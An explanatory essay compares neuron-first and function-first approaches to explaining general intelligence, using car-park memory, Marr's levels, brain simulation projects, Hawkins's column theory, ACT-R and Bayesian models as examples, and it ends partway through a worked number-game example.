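# Bottom-up neuroscience and top-down cognitive science as routes to understanding general intelligence

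## What the two approaches try to explain

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. Nobody can yet fully explain how humans do this, and researchers disagree about where to start. The bottom-up approach starts from neurons and the connections between them and builds upward. The top-down approach starts from what the mind does and breaks that into simpler functions. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) call these approaches "mechanism-first" and "function-first" in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, which are perhaps clearer names. The choice also matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level or above, because each approach suggests building something different.

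### One ability, explained twice

Remembering where one parked the car is a convenient example because psychologists have studied it directly and neuroscientists have studied something similar in rats.

In *Where did you park your car?* (1991), the psychologists Pinto and Baddeley asked 41 people at a research unit where they had parked on the morning and afternoon of each of the previous 12 working days. People remembered the latest days much better than the earlier ones. A second experiment suggests that fading alone doesn't explain this. It tested 80 volunteers who had come only once, after two hours, a week or a month, and their recall was excellent at every delay. In a third experiment, 63 people came twice, two weeks apart, and had to recall where they had parked on one of the visits four weeks after it. They did worse than the volunteers in the second experiment, and their recall declined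 over time. Pinto and Baddeley concluded that forgetting depends on elapsed time together with competition from similar memories.

This is a top-down explanation. It splits the ability into storing an episode and later telling it apart from similar ones. Both are cognitive functions, meaning things a mind does. They are described without reference to neurons, so the explanation would still hold if brains were made of something else.

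A bottom-up explanation needs an inventory of parts. A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which affect other cells. The human brain has about a hundred billion neurons, a round figure from Burgess's talk *How your brain tells you where you are*. Neurons influence one another mostly at synapses, where the end of one cell releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and acts on the next cell. The philosopher Craver, in *Levels* (2015), points out that a synapse counts as one object because of what its pieces do together, even though it is neither a cell nor part of a single cell.

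Synapses change with use. In long-term potentiation, a rapid burst of stimulation leaves transmission across a synapse stronger. The standard rules for such changes work over milliseconds, so they don't easily explain how a driver learns from a single try lasting several seconds. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, a 2024 review, describes a slower kind of change that can make a neuron respond to a particular place after a single trial. Circuits, the level above synapses, are sets of neurons whose connections let them do something together. Circuits overlap, and *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) compares a neuron that belongs to two of them to a drummer who plays in both a rock band and a jazz quartet.

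In *From Rapid Place Learning to Behavioral Performance*, Bast, Wilson and colleagues (2009) studied how rats use a place they have learned only once. Medical Xpress (2009), in its report on the study, compared this with parking. Each rat swam in a two-meter pool to find a hidden platform, which the experimenters moved every day. On its second swim of the day, a rat could use what it had learned on the first. In test swims before surgery, the 89 rats spent 28.5% of their time in the correct zone, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

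The team then destroyed parts of the hippocampus, a structure beneath the temporal lobe where some neurons, called place cells, fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Rats that kept about 40% of the hippocampus, in its middle region, could still do the task. Rats that kept a similar amount at one end, near a region called the septum, could not do it properly, though they still did better than chance. The surviving tissue at that end looked healthy by the usual measures, with synapses that strengthened normally and place cells that fired precisely, but it lacked the middle region's connections to the areas that control behavior.

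In the bottom-up account, roughly, one visit to a spot changes synapses in the hippocampus, certain cells then fire for that spot, and connections from the middle of the hippocampus help turn the firing into a walk in the right direction. This account predicts which injuries will leave someone wandering around the car park. Only the psychologists' account predicts that the memory of Tuesday's space will interfere with the memory of Wednesday's, but it doesn't predict the effects of injuries. The cellular process is also more complicated than storing a label. Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, followed the same place cells in mice for seven days. More and more of the cells kept a stable preferred spot as the mice learned, but the evidence suggested that synaptic changes re-formed even these stable preferences in each session.

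### Why general intelligence is harder to explain than a skill

Some abilities have a shape that one can write down. The British neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), used the housefly as an example. A research group in Tübingen had spent 14 years on how the fly steers by sight, and found about five separate, inflexible systems. One of them lands the fly whenever the view ahead expands fast enough. Another tracks a moving target, and its visual input fits in a line:

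R = D(ψ) − r(ψ) · ψ̇

Here ψ is the target's angle in the fly's visual field and ψ̇ is its rate of change. The term D keeps the target centered, and r is close to constant. The built-in values suit another fly a few inches away. If the target is an elephant a hundred yards off, the fly sets out to intercept it and fails. Marr guessed that a description like this covered about 60% of fly vision.

A person who has forgotten where the car is, by contrast, might check the time on the parking ticket, call the friend who was in the passenger seat, or walk the rows pressing the key fob. They might recall that the lower floors fill up by nine and head for the roof. None of these strategies is place memory, and no list of situations and responses would cover them all, because almost anything the person knows could turn out to be relevant.

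That causes trouble for both approaches. A top-down researcher has to say what the task is, and general intelligence has no single task. A bottom-up researcher wants a test that isolates the ability, as the second swim of the day isolated one-trial memory, but such a test is hard to design for an ability that draws on all the others. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a pessimistic version of this point in 1983. He divided the mind into specialized modules and central systems that draw on everything a person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that he confined the modules to fairly low-level systems, such as those for perception and language. He thought that the more a mental process depends on the whole of what someone believes, the less likely anyone is to understand it.

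### Marr's levels and the cash register

Marr's better-known contribution is a set of questions to ask about any system that processes information. His example was a supermarket cash register.

Marr used the term "computational theory" for an account of what a machine computes and why. A cash register adds because shoppers and shopkeepers expect prices to combine in certain ways. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not affect the bill, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each. Buying something and returning it should leave the customer where they began. These four rules are not enough to define addition, though Marr wrote that they were. Taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes also obeys them, and would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item together. A further rule, such as that ten identical tins cost ten times as much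 as one, excludes that case. Marr was still right that one can work out what a register ought to compute from the demands of shopping, without opening the machine.

Marr's next level, representation and algorithm, describes the procedure. A cash register needs a way to write numbers and steps for combining them. With decimal numerals, it can add the rightmost digits, carry when the sum exceeds nine, and move left. Thirty-seven can also be written as 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, but the carrying procedure depends on the notation and does not work for Roman numerals.

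Last, something physical has to carry out the steps. An old cash register uses gears, a newer one uses wires and transistors, and a child adding on paper may follow the same procedure with neither. Marr also mentions a computer that plays perfect tic-tac-toe and is made of Tinkertoys, a children's building set.

Marr described these levels as loosely coupled. Hardware influences the choice of procedure. By his figure, a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as switching elements, so methods that do many things at once suit a brain better. Some facts about vision, such as the afterimage of a light bulb, also belong mainly to the hardware. But a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, and Marr thought few people would accept an explanation that described the neural switching and left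 out the fact that the drawing fits two different cubes.

In the parking studies, the driver's memory has to supply the car's latest location, not last week's, because the car is in only one of them. Pinto and Baddeley's findings narrow down what the procedure could be, since the pattern of errors shows how people pick one episode from several. Bast and colleagues' lesion work concerns the hardware.

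The number of levels need not be three. In an earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) listed four, separating the mechanisms that run an algorithm from the hardware that realizes them.

### What "level" means

People who argue about neurons and minds use the word "level" constantly, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

The word "levels" often refers to size. Molecules are smaller than synapses, synapses are smaller than neurons, and the hippocampus is larger than all of them. Craver calls Marr's levels "different ways of describing one and the same thing", which differ in how much they abstract from the physical details. For example, addition and the carrying procedure are two descriptions of the same calculation, not a large object and a smaller one inside it. Because Marr's levels don't depend on size, one can ask all of his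 questions about a single synapse or the whole brain.

"Level" can also refer to a scientific discipline, as when people place psychology above neuroscience and neuroscience above chemistry. This ranking corresponds poorly to the size of what each discipline studies. Neuroscientists study ions, cells, brain regions and the behavior of whole animals, so the label "neuroscientific" doesn't indicate the size of the things an explanation describes.

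Craver prefers a narrower sense of "level", in which one thing is at a lower level than another only if the first is a working part of the second. For example, running a maze depends on the hippocampus, which forms a map of the maze. Forming the map depends on changes at synapses, and those changes depend on molecules called NMDA receptors. Levels in this sense are local to a mechanism. A hippocampal cell is at a lower level than the hippocampus but not a kidney, because it is not a working part of the kidney.

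Mixing these senses leads people to disagree when their claims are compatible. Suppose one researcher says that memory has to be explained at the cellular level and another says at the computational level. Both could be right, because "cellular" refers to a size and "computational" to a kind of question. Mace and colleagues think neurons-first researchers make this sort of mistake. An experiment that switches cells on and off shows that those cells affect memory, but it doesn't show that individual cells are the right scale at which to look for the hardware of the memory procedure. That hardware might be a large population of cells.

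### Three claims that go by the name of reductionism

Part of the dispute remains even after "level" is clarified, because "reductionism" also covers several claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes these claims in biology, and the same claims can be made about minds.

One, about composition, is that minds consist of nothing but physical parts. Most people on both sides accept this. The encyclopedia calls the equivalent view of organisms the default among philosophers and biologists. The view is more disputed for minds, and some philosophers argue that even a complete physical account would leave out subjective experience. Their objection matters less for the argument over general intelligence, which is mainly about what minds can do.

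Another claim is that facts about minds follow from facts about their parts. In the strong version, one could deduce the theories of psychology from the theories of neuroscience, much as one proves a theorem. In a more modest version, one could explain particular abilities by their parts, one at a time, which is what Craver expects to happen. Critics who compare the bottom-up approach to deriving biology from quantum physics usually accept that the derivation is possible in principle but deny that anyone could carry it out.

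The remaining claim is that research should begin with the parts. This does not follow from composition. A cash register consists entirely of physical parts, but its gears are a poor place to begin if one wants to know why it adds prices instead of multiplying them. The claim also does not require strong derivation. Mace and colleagues regard experiments on cells and molecules as indispensable, but consider it premature to explain memory in those terms alone.

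People disagree mainly about derivation and the advice about research, and four positions are common. Neurons-first researchers look for explanations of behavior in cells and molecules, and doubt that anything at a higher level has causal effects of its own. Mace and colleagues describe the philosopher John Bickle as holding this view. Functions-first researchers such as Griffiths and colleagues begin with the problems a mind has to solve, and only then look for the mental processes and neurons that carry out the solutions. Others work from both ends, and use findings about cells and findings about behavior to correct each other. Some AI researchers do without either kind of theory. They train large systems on data and expect general ability to appear before anyone has explained it.

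## The case for starting from neurons

People start from neurons because the human brain is the one system that everyone agrees has general intelligence, so it must contain whatever general intelligence requires. A theory that comes only from thinking about tasks might describe something no brain does, or something that wouldn't work at all.

Francis Crick, who turned to the brain after helping to discover the structure of DNA, complained that psychology treats the brain as a black box, which works only if the box is simple. Otherwise several theories soon fit the behavior equally well, and someone has to look inside to choose between them. For example, in a well-known experiment from the 1960s, the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response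 time, and Sternberg concluded that people check the digits one at a time. James Townsend later showed that a system that checks all the digits at once, but works more slowly when there are more of them, can produce the same times. More average response times of this kind won't separate the two theories, but recordings from the cells that do the checking might.

The history of biology also supported Crick's view. Before 1953, geneticists could predict how traits pass from parents to offspring, but they couldn't explain how a cell copies a gene. The double helix suggested an answer almost immediately, because each strand can serve as a template for the other. Crick hoped that finding the right mechanism would do the same for the mind. The precedent is a little less favorable to him than it looks, because Mendel's breeding experiments had given biologists a reason to look for genes long before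 anyone knew what genes were made of.

In *Neurophilosophy* (1986), the philosopher Patricia Churchland expected psychology and neuroscience to develop together, each correcting the other. She doubted that everyday categories such as belief would survive the process. She rejected the idea that psychologists could finish their theory before considering the brain.

### From one neuron to a simulated network

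A resting neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other cells push this voltage up or down, and it then leaks back toward its resting value. If it climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike. The leaky integrate-and-fire model reduces all this to one equation and a rule:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

Here V is the voltage, V_rest is its resting value, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage settles. The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which grows as the voltage moves away from rest. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron spikes and V goes back to V_rest.

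For a steady current that begins when the neuron is at rest, the solution is

V − V_rest = R I (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Suppose τ is 20 ms, R is 10 megaohms, I is 2 nanoamperes and the threshold is 15 mV above rest. Then R I is 20 mV, which is where the voltage would settle if the neuron never fired. The voltage reaches 15 mV when e^(−t/20) has fallen to a quarter, so t = 20 × ln 4, or about 28 ms. The cycle then repeats, at roughly 36 spikes a second. Doubling the current shortens the wait to about 9 ms and nearly triples the firing rate. Halving the original current stops the neuron from firing, because the voltage then levels off at 10 mV.

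To build a network, a modeler adds synapses. Each spike in one neuron then raises or lowers the voltage of others after a short delay, depending on the type of synapse, by an amount that represents the synapse's strength. If each spike raises the voltage by half a millivolt, 30 arriving together will fire the neuron in the example, but 30 spread evenly over a second won't come close, because almost two thirds of each increase leaks away within 20 ms. The network is therefore sensitive to timing, even though the modeler didn't add a rule about it.

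In steps of perhaps a tenth of a millisecond, the computer repeatedly updates every voltage, finds the neurons that have crossed the threshold and delivers their spikes. The modeler takes the wiring from anatomy, fits the constants to electrical recordings from real cells, and compares the network's activity with other recordings that were not used in the fitting. If the two agree, the modeler can remove or alter parts to find out which ones produce the activity. That last step is needed to explain the activity, because matching the recordings doesn't show what causes it.

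Many modelers want more realism than this. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the flow of sodium and potassium that produces a spike in a squid's nerve fiber, so modelers no longer had to add a separate rule for the spike. Other models divide a neuron's branches into many compartments, each with its own voltage. For this added realism, modelers have to measure or guess many more constants for every cell.

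### Bickle's molecular account of memory

Bickle looks below neurons, to molecules, and calls his view ruthless reductionism. The method is to alter a molecule in an animal's cells and track how the animal's behavior changes. When this works, he thinks that the molecular account explains the behavior directly and that psychology only helped researchers find the right molecule.

His best example is memory consolidation, the process that turns a new memory into a lasting one. A protein called CREB is central to it, as Bickle (2021) recounts in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*. In outline, strong activity at a synapse lets calcium into the receiving cell, which raises the level of cyclic AMP, a small messenger molecule. Cyclic AMP releases part of an enzyme, and that part travels to the cell's nucleus and activates CREB. CREB then turns on genes whose products help make the change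 at the synapse last.

In 1994 Roussoudan Bourtchuladze, Alcino Silva and colleagues tested mice that lacked the two main forms of CREB. The mice received a mild shock in a chamber. When they were put back in it half an hour later, they froze in fear, as normal mice do, but a day later they froze much less. In slices of their hippocampus, long-term potentiation faded within about 90 minutes. So without enough CREB, both the memory and the change at the synapse began normally but failed to last.

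Later experiments linked CREB to memory allocation, the process that determines which cells hold a memory. Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues raised the level of CREB in some neurons of the amygdala, a region important for fear. Those neurons were much more likely than their neighbors to become part of a new fear memory. Killing them afterward removed the memory, while killing a similar number of other neurons did not.

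This work is impressive and explains something about memory, but it's less clear that it explains memory itself. In 1997 Silva's group found that mice with the same mutation formed normal long-term memories if their training sessions were further apart. These mice still had some CREB of another form, so the result doesn't show that memories can form without the protein, but it does show that CREB isn't a simple switch for memory. CREB also helps turn on genes in the liver for making glucose during a fast. Its effect on memory depends on the cell it is in and on what that cell connects to.

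The molecular account also doesn't explain what makes a memory about one thing rather than another. CREB presumably helps preserve a driver's memories of both Tuesday's parking space and Wednesday's, so it can't explain why the driver confuses the two. Allocation comes closer, since it concerns which cells hold which memory, but identifying the cells doesn't explain how their activity represents the third row on the left. Bickle could reply that the molecular account is unfinished. That seems right, but the missing parts concern how large groups of cells work together, so finishing it would require studying levels above molecules. For now, CREB is one well-established cause of lasting memory, and the account built on it explains one component of remembering.

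### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to study large numbers of neurons by simulating them. *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry*, published in 2015, presented the main result of his Blue Brain Project, a digital reconstruction of a piece of a young rat's cortex, the outer sheet of the brain. The piece came from an area that handles touch. It measured 0.29 cubic millimeters and contained about 31,000 neurons, which the team sorted into 207 types by shape and electrical behavior. About 37 million synapses formed about 8 million connections between the neurons.

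Nobody had mapped those 37 million synapses in a real rat, so the team inferred them from sparse data. It placed reconstructed neurons in the volume, found where their branches overlapped, and kept enough contacts to match the densities anatomists had measured. The simulated tissue then reproduced a range of experiments on real tissue without further tuning. This is good evidence that general rules about cell types and wiring can fill in a lot of missing detail, but it isn't evidence about intelligence, because the simulated tissue had no body or task and a human brain has about three million times as many neurons.

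Markram had promised much more. In 2009 he told a TED audience that, if Blue Brain succeeded, a hologram of a simulated brain would address them in ten years (Mineault, 2026, *The Future of the Brain, past and present*). In 2013 he became the founding director of the Human Brain Project, one of the largest research efforts the European Union has ever funded, and said that it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

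The trouble started almost at once, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. In 2014 Markram and the project's two other executives cut much of its cognitive neuroscience, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. An independent committee recommended bringing cognitive neuroscience back, and in early 2015 the board dissolved the three-person leadership. So part of the dispute was over whether a project to understand the brain needs researchers who study what the brain does.

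The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. It had received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. In *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the project counts more than 3,000 publications and 155 participating institutions. It produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, a model of part of the hippocampus with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, and EBRAINS, an online platform for data and simulation tools. It also supported a trial in 11 French hospitals of whether personalized brain models can help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures. Those models represent the activity of whole regions and leave out individual neurons. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who took part in the project, told *Nature*, "I don’t see the brain; I see bits of the brain".

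The project's troubles may not all be due to its bottom-up approach. It had about a hundred institutions, changing leaders and less money than its funders had promised, and bad management can ruin a good idea. Mineault also points out that many of the tools for measuring the necessary details didn't exist, and that the project never planned to make those measurements itself. Efforts to collect such data, including the cell atlases of the Allen Institute in Seattle, did much better over the same decade.

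But one objection would have applied even if the project had been well run. The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini argued in 2014 that putting every subcellular detail into a vast simulation was "not likely to shed light on the underlying computations". Mineault quotes reviewers of a more recent paper from the collaboration, who found its results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have given the same ones. Without a question about what the circuit does, the modelers had no way to know which details they could leave out.

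### One algorithm, repeated

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm before turning to neuroscience, offers a way around this problem. If the cortex consists of many copies of one circuit, researchers only have to understand that circuit.

The idea comes from the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that neighboring neurons in the cortex share inputs and connect heavily with one another. He called such a group a cortical column, and proposed that mammals became intelligent by evolving more copies of it. Hawkins adds a theory that each column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with how the sensor moves. The column stores what it senses in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. For example, a column that receives input from a fingertip moving over a mug can learn where the rim is relative to the handle. Hawkins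 thinks columns handle abstract subjects such as mathematics in the same way. This would make general intelligence much less mysterious, since one learning method would cover everything.

In *The atoms of neural computation*, a 2014 article in *Science*, Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean disputed the idea that the cortex is built from one common circuit. After nearly four decades, they wrote, there was still no agreement on what that circuit was or what it computed. They suggested that the cortex might instead contain many different building blocks, such as circuits for recognizing patterns, holding things in mind, and binding a variable to a value (as when "dog" fills the role of subject in a sentence).

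A famous experiment by Mriganka Sur and colleagues seems to support Hawkins. They redirected visual signals in young ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that area learned to process them. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, answer that this worked only between primary sensory areas, which may well be alike. The rewired area also kept some of its original properties, and the resulting vision had defects. They knew of no successful attempt to send visual signals to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning.

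They also list physical differences between cortical areas. Spines are the small bumps on neurons that receive most excitatory synapses, and some neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many as those in the primary visual cortex. The areas also differ in their interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory cells with local connections. About 75% of those in the primary visual cortex belong to one chemical type, while a different type is the most common in the prefrontal cortex. In the motor cortex, signals mainly run down from the upper layers, while sensory areas have prominent upward connections.

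Hawkins could accept every item on this list. A cell with more spines might do the same thing with more inputs. Anatomical measurements don't show whether two areas run different algorithms or the same one with different settings, because deciding that requires knowing at least one of the algorithms, which anatomy doesn't reveal. Marcus and colleagues allow that a standard template might cover the whole cortex, with local rules adjusting the last stage of the wiring, which is fairly close to Hawkins's position.

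Their argument from deep learning is now out of date. In 2014 they could say that deep learning, which they took as the software analogue of a uniform cortex, had made little progress with reasoning or understanding language. Large language models now do both, and they consist largely of one kind of block repeated many times. This shows that a uniform architecture can support very different abilities once training has set its connections, though it's still unknown whether the cortex works that way.

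Hawkins's own theory has now been implemented in software. His company Numenta announced in January 2025 that the Thousand Brains Project would become an independent nonprofit, with Viviane Clay and seven full-time employees. The project's white paper, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), describes Monty, a system built from units that represent columns. Each unit receives input from a small patch of an object and keeps a list of hypotheses about which object it is, how it is oriented and where on it the patch lies. When the sensor moves, the unit calculates its new position on the object under each hypothesis and adds evidence to the hypotheses that fit the new patch. If a mug and a soup can are both still plausible, Monty moves the sensor to where the handle should be. Units sensing different patches can also pool their evidence.

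Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. It named 98.6% correctly in orientations it had learned, 88.1% with new orientations and noisy input, and 73.1% when the experimenters also turned every object the same blue. After a single view of each object, Monty got about half right, compared with about 30% for an image-recognition network trained from scratch on the same views. A network pretrained on 14 million images named objects about as well as Monty but judged their orientation less accurately. It also forgot earlier objects when it had to learn them one at a time, while Monty mostly didn't.

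These advantages are real, but the problem was small, with each object alone and motionless in a simulator. Monty also stores points and computes rotations directly instead of simulating neurons, and Leadholm and colleagues say that biological realism was not their focus. So the tests support reference frames as a way to recognize objects, but they don't show that columns use them. They also don't yet address Hawkins's larger claim that the same unit could learn mathematics.

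Progress since then has been steady but fairly modest, and Monty remains a system for perceiving objects. In its January 2026 review, *2025 Review / 2026 Direction & Goals*, the Thousand Brains Project reports that Monty moved a sensor in the real world for the first time in 2025. Its April update, *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review*, lists a working prototype link to a physics simulator and better modeling of multi-part objects, which the project is still improving.

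### Copying a brain without understanding it

Brain emulation is the most extreme form of the bottom-up approach. Researchers would scan a particular brain in enough detail to recover its connectome (the map of its neurons and connections) and the properties of its cells, then run the result on a computer. If the copy is good enough, it should behave as the original did. Researchers wouldn't need to know what the cortex computes, whether it uses one algorithm or many, or how to define general intelligence.

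Emulation is attractive if one thinks that theories of how the brain works are a long way off. Other bottom-up projects have to work out what the brain's parts are doing, whereas emulation depends on measurement and computing power, which engineers know how to improve. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. Researchers have started with worms and flies, whose connectomes they already have.

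Getting the right numbers for a copy of a brain is harder than storing them. A hundred billion neurons with ten thousand synapses each make 10^15 synapses, and one four-byte number for each would take four petabytes, which a data center can hold easily. But even the leaky integrate-and-fire model needs a time constant, a resistance and a threshold for every neuron, plus a strength for every synapse, and a picture of the wiring doesn't directly provide them. If the copy is to keep learning, it also needs the rules by which its synapses change, which probably means including some of the chemistry that Bickle writes about.

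Emulation still requires some theory. Someone building an emulation has to decide which details of spikes, molecules and the shapes of cells matter, and can test that decision only by checking whether the copy behaves properly. This takes much less theory than explaining intelligence does, which is the main attraction of emulation. But a successful emulation could be generally intelligent while its makers still had no idea why. They could at least study it more easily than a biological brain, because they could pause it, copy it and alter it one synapse at a time.

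## The case for starting from cognitive functions

Researchers who start from cognitive functions expect that people who collect parts without asking what the parts are for will face a milder form of the brain emulators' problem.

In 1901 divers recovered a corroded lump of bronze from an ancient shipwreck near the Greek island of Antikythera. It contained gears, and X-rays later let researchers count the teeth. One gear has 223 teeth, a number that knowledge of gears alone can't explain. Ancient astronomers knew that eclipses repeat in a cycle of 223 lunar months, and the gear helps drive a dial for predicting them.

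Marr made a similar argument about neurons. Recordings have shown since 1953 that many cells in the retina compare the light at one spot with the light around it, but they don't show what the comparison is for. Marr and Ellen Hildreth proposed in 1980 that it helps find edges. Brightness changes fastest at an edge, so its second derivative passes through zero there, and subtracting the surroundings from the center gives roughly a blurred second derivative. Other researchers think the subtraction mainly saves signal capacity, because neighboring points in a scene are usually about equally bright. Their theory also explains why the subtraction weakens in dim light, when pooling light from neighboring points becomes more useful. The cells may well do both. Under either theory, researchers had to think about the problem of seeing before they could make much sense of the recordings.

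### Newell's complaint

Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of artificial intelligence, applied this approach to intelligence as a whole. They proposed that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system, which is a machine, made of any material, that stores patterns standing for things, combines them into larger expressions, and has procedures for creating and changing those expressions. They also thought that a large enough symbol system could always be organized to be generally intelligent. They used programs as experiments. A researcher writes a theory of how people solve a puzzle as a program, then runs it to see whether it solves the puzzle and gets stuck where people do. The proposal is now hard to test because people disagree about whether a large language model counts as a symbol system.

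Allen Newell didn't think that ordinary experiments would produce a theory on this scale. He praised the experiments in his commentary on a symposium, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972), but complained that their results didn't combine into a larger understanding. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions that they hoped to settle. One was whether people search memory serially or in parallel. Sternberg's experiment seemed to answer this until Townsend showed that it didn't. Another was whether memories fade or interfere with one another, which Pinto and Baddeley were still investigating in their car park study almost twenty years later. Newell feared that thirty more years of this work would yield another hundred phenomena and forty more either-or questions, with the old ones still unsettled.

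Allen Newell thought the trouble with averaging results was that people can do the same task in different ways. At a symposium, David Klahr presented data on how quickly people can tell how many dots are in a small group. One analysis gave 66 milliseconds for each extra dot. When Klahr kept only one person's responses, and only those made without moving the eyes, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. An average over several methods can look regular without describing how anyone does the task.

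To work out which method someone is using, a researcher needs a theory of the control structure, which determines the next mental operation. Without one, somebody can always suggest another way the person might have done the task. Newell recommended models complete enough to perform the tasks themselves. Researchers could also study every aspect of one large task, such as chess, or build a single program that performs many tasks. He mostly pursued the single program, Soar, and worked on it until he died in 1992, according to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015).

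### How a cognitive architecture runs

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a program that models the parts of the mind that stay the same across tasks, such as its memory systems and its way of choosing the next step. The modeler adds the knowledge needed for a particular task. The other well-known example is ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson, which stores knowledge as facts and if-then rules and applies one rule at a time.

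Suppose a modeler uses ACT-R to simulate a driver leaving work. A much simplified run would go like this:

1. The current goal is to find the car, and its location is unknown. A rule matches this situation: if the goal is to find the car and the location is unknown, request a parking episode from memory. Applying the rule takes 50 milliseconds of simulated time.
2. Memory contains an episode for each working day. The program retrieves the one with the highest activation, a number that represents how available a memory is. Higher activation also makes retrieval faster.
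3. The episode contains "third row, left". Another rule now matches: if a location has arrived, make it the destination. This takes another 50 milliseconds.
4. With a destination set, a rule for walking matches, and the simulated driver sets off.

The activation of a memory depends on when the person has used it before:

B = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

Each t is the time since one use. Cues such as "today" add to B, and the program adds random noise. Without cues, B is about 0.35 higher for a space used one day ago than for one used two days ago. For spaces used 11 and 12 days ago, the gap is only 0.04. At a common noise setting, the program retrieves the more recent episode about 73% of the time in the first pair and 53% in the second, which is close to guessing. So the model confuses old parking spaces more than recent ones, as the people in Pinto and Baddeley's study seem to have done.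 Someone who has parked there only once has no other visits to confuse with that one, which fits the excellent recall of the volunteers who came once. The equation comes from general research on memory and was not designed for car parks.

If the driver remembers nothing, the ACT-R modeler must have written a rule for that case. Soar handles this more generally. When its rules don't determine what to do next, it sets up a subgoal to resolve the difficulty, searches for a solution, and stores the result as a new rule. This is closer to what people do when they check the parking ticket or walk the rows pressing the key fob.

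Architectures rule out some results, so we learn something when they are wrong. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that neither Soar nor ACT-R would allow memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes, or memory to be better for longer lists of words. In the equation above, an unused memory can only lose activation. The shared machinery addresses part of Newell's complaint, but the modeler still writes the parking rules and would have to write different ones for chess. Much of the flexibility therefore comes from the modeler, which is a real weakness if the aim is to explain general intelligence.

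### Why memory should forget

ACT-R's activation equation has a top-down origin. In the late 1980s Anderson developed rational analysis, which assumes that the mind is well adapted to its environment. The researcher states what a mental process is for, describes the environment, and assumes as few mental limits as possible. The researcher then derives the optimal behavior, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ.

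Anderson took the goal of memory to be having the right fact ready without searching through everything. The best policy is then to rank memories by how likely they are to be useful now. To find out what that ranking should look like, Anderson and Lael Schooler studied words in *New York Times* headlines, words that parents said to children, and the senders of Anderson's email. In all three, an item's chance of appearing again fell quickly after its last appearance, then more slowly. They reported in 1991 that human forgetting follows a similar curve.

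On this account, forgetting is sensible because where you parked last March is very unlikely to matter today. CREB and the rest of the chemistry Bickle describes may explain how a memory lasts, but they don't explain why its availability should follow this curve. The argument depends on describing the right environment. Human memory didn't evolve to read headlines, and the case is convincing mainly because three such different records gave similar curves.

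### The number game

Bayesian models apply the same approach to learning from incomplete evidence. The modeler lists the hypotheses a learner might consider and gives each a prior, the probability it has before any evidence. Bayes' rule then gives its probability after the data:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing data d if hypothesis h is true. The sum runs over all hypotheses, so the final probabilities add up to one.

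Joshua Tenenbaum's number game shows how this works. A computer has a hidden rule that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100. People see a few numbers that fit and judge which others would. Suppose they see 16, 8, 2 and 64. All four are even, but most people think of powers of two almost at once, so they expect 32 to fit but not 10.

Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and, leaving out 1, six powers of two. If the computer draws its examples at random from the numbers that fit, each example has a probability of 1/50 under "even numbers" and 1/6 under "powers of two". After four examples, with repeats allowed, the ratio of the likelihoods is

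(1/6)⁴ / (1/50)⁴ = (50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800

The hypothesis "even numbers" fits the data, but if it were true, the data would be a remarkable coincidence. A learner who starts out thinking that "even numbers" is ten times as likely as "powers of two" still slightly favors "even numbers" after seeing only 16, by 1.2 to 1. After all four examples, the learner favors "powers of two" by about 480 to 1.

The prior matters too. "Powers of two except 32" has only five members, so its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two". Nobody guesses it, and it scores low in the model only because the modeler gives such an odd rule a very low prior.

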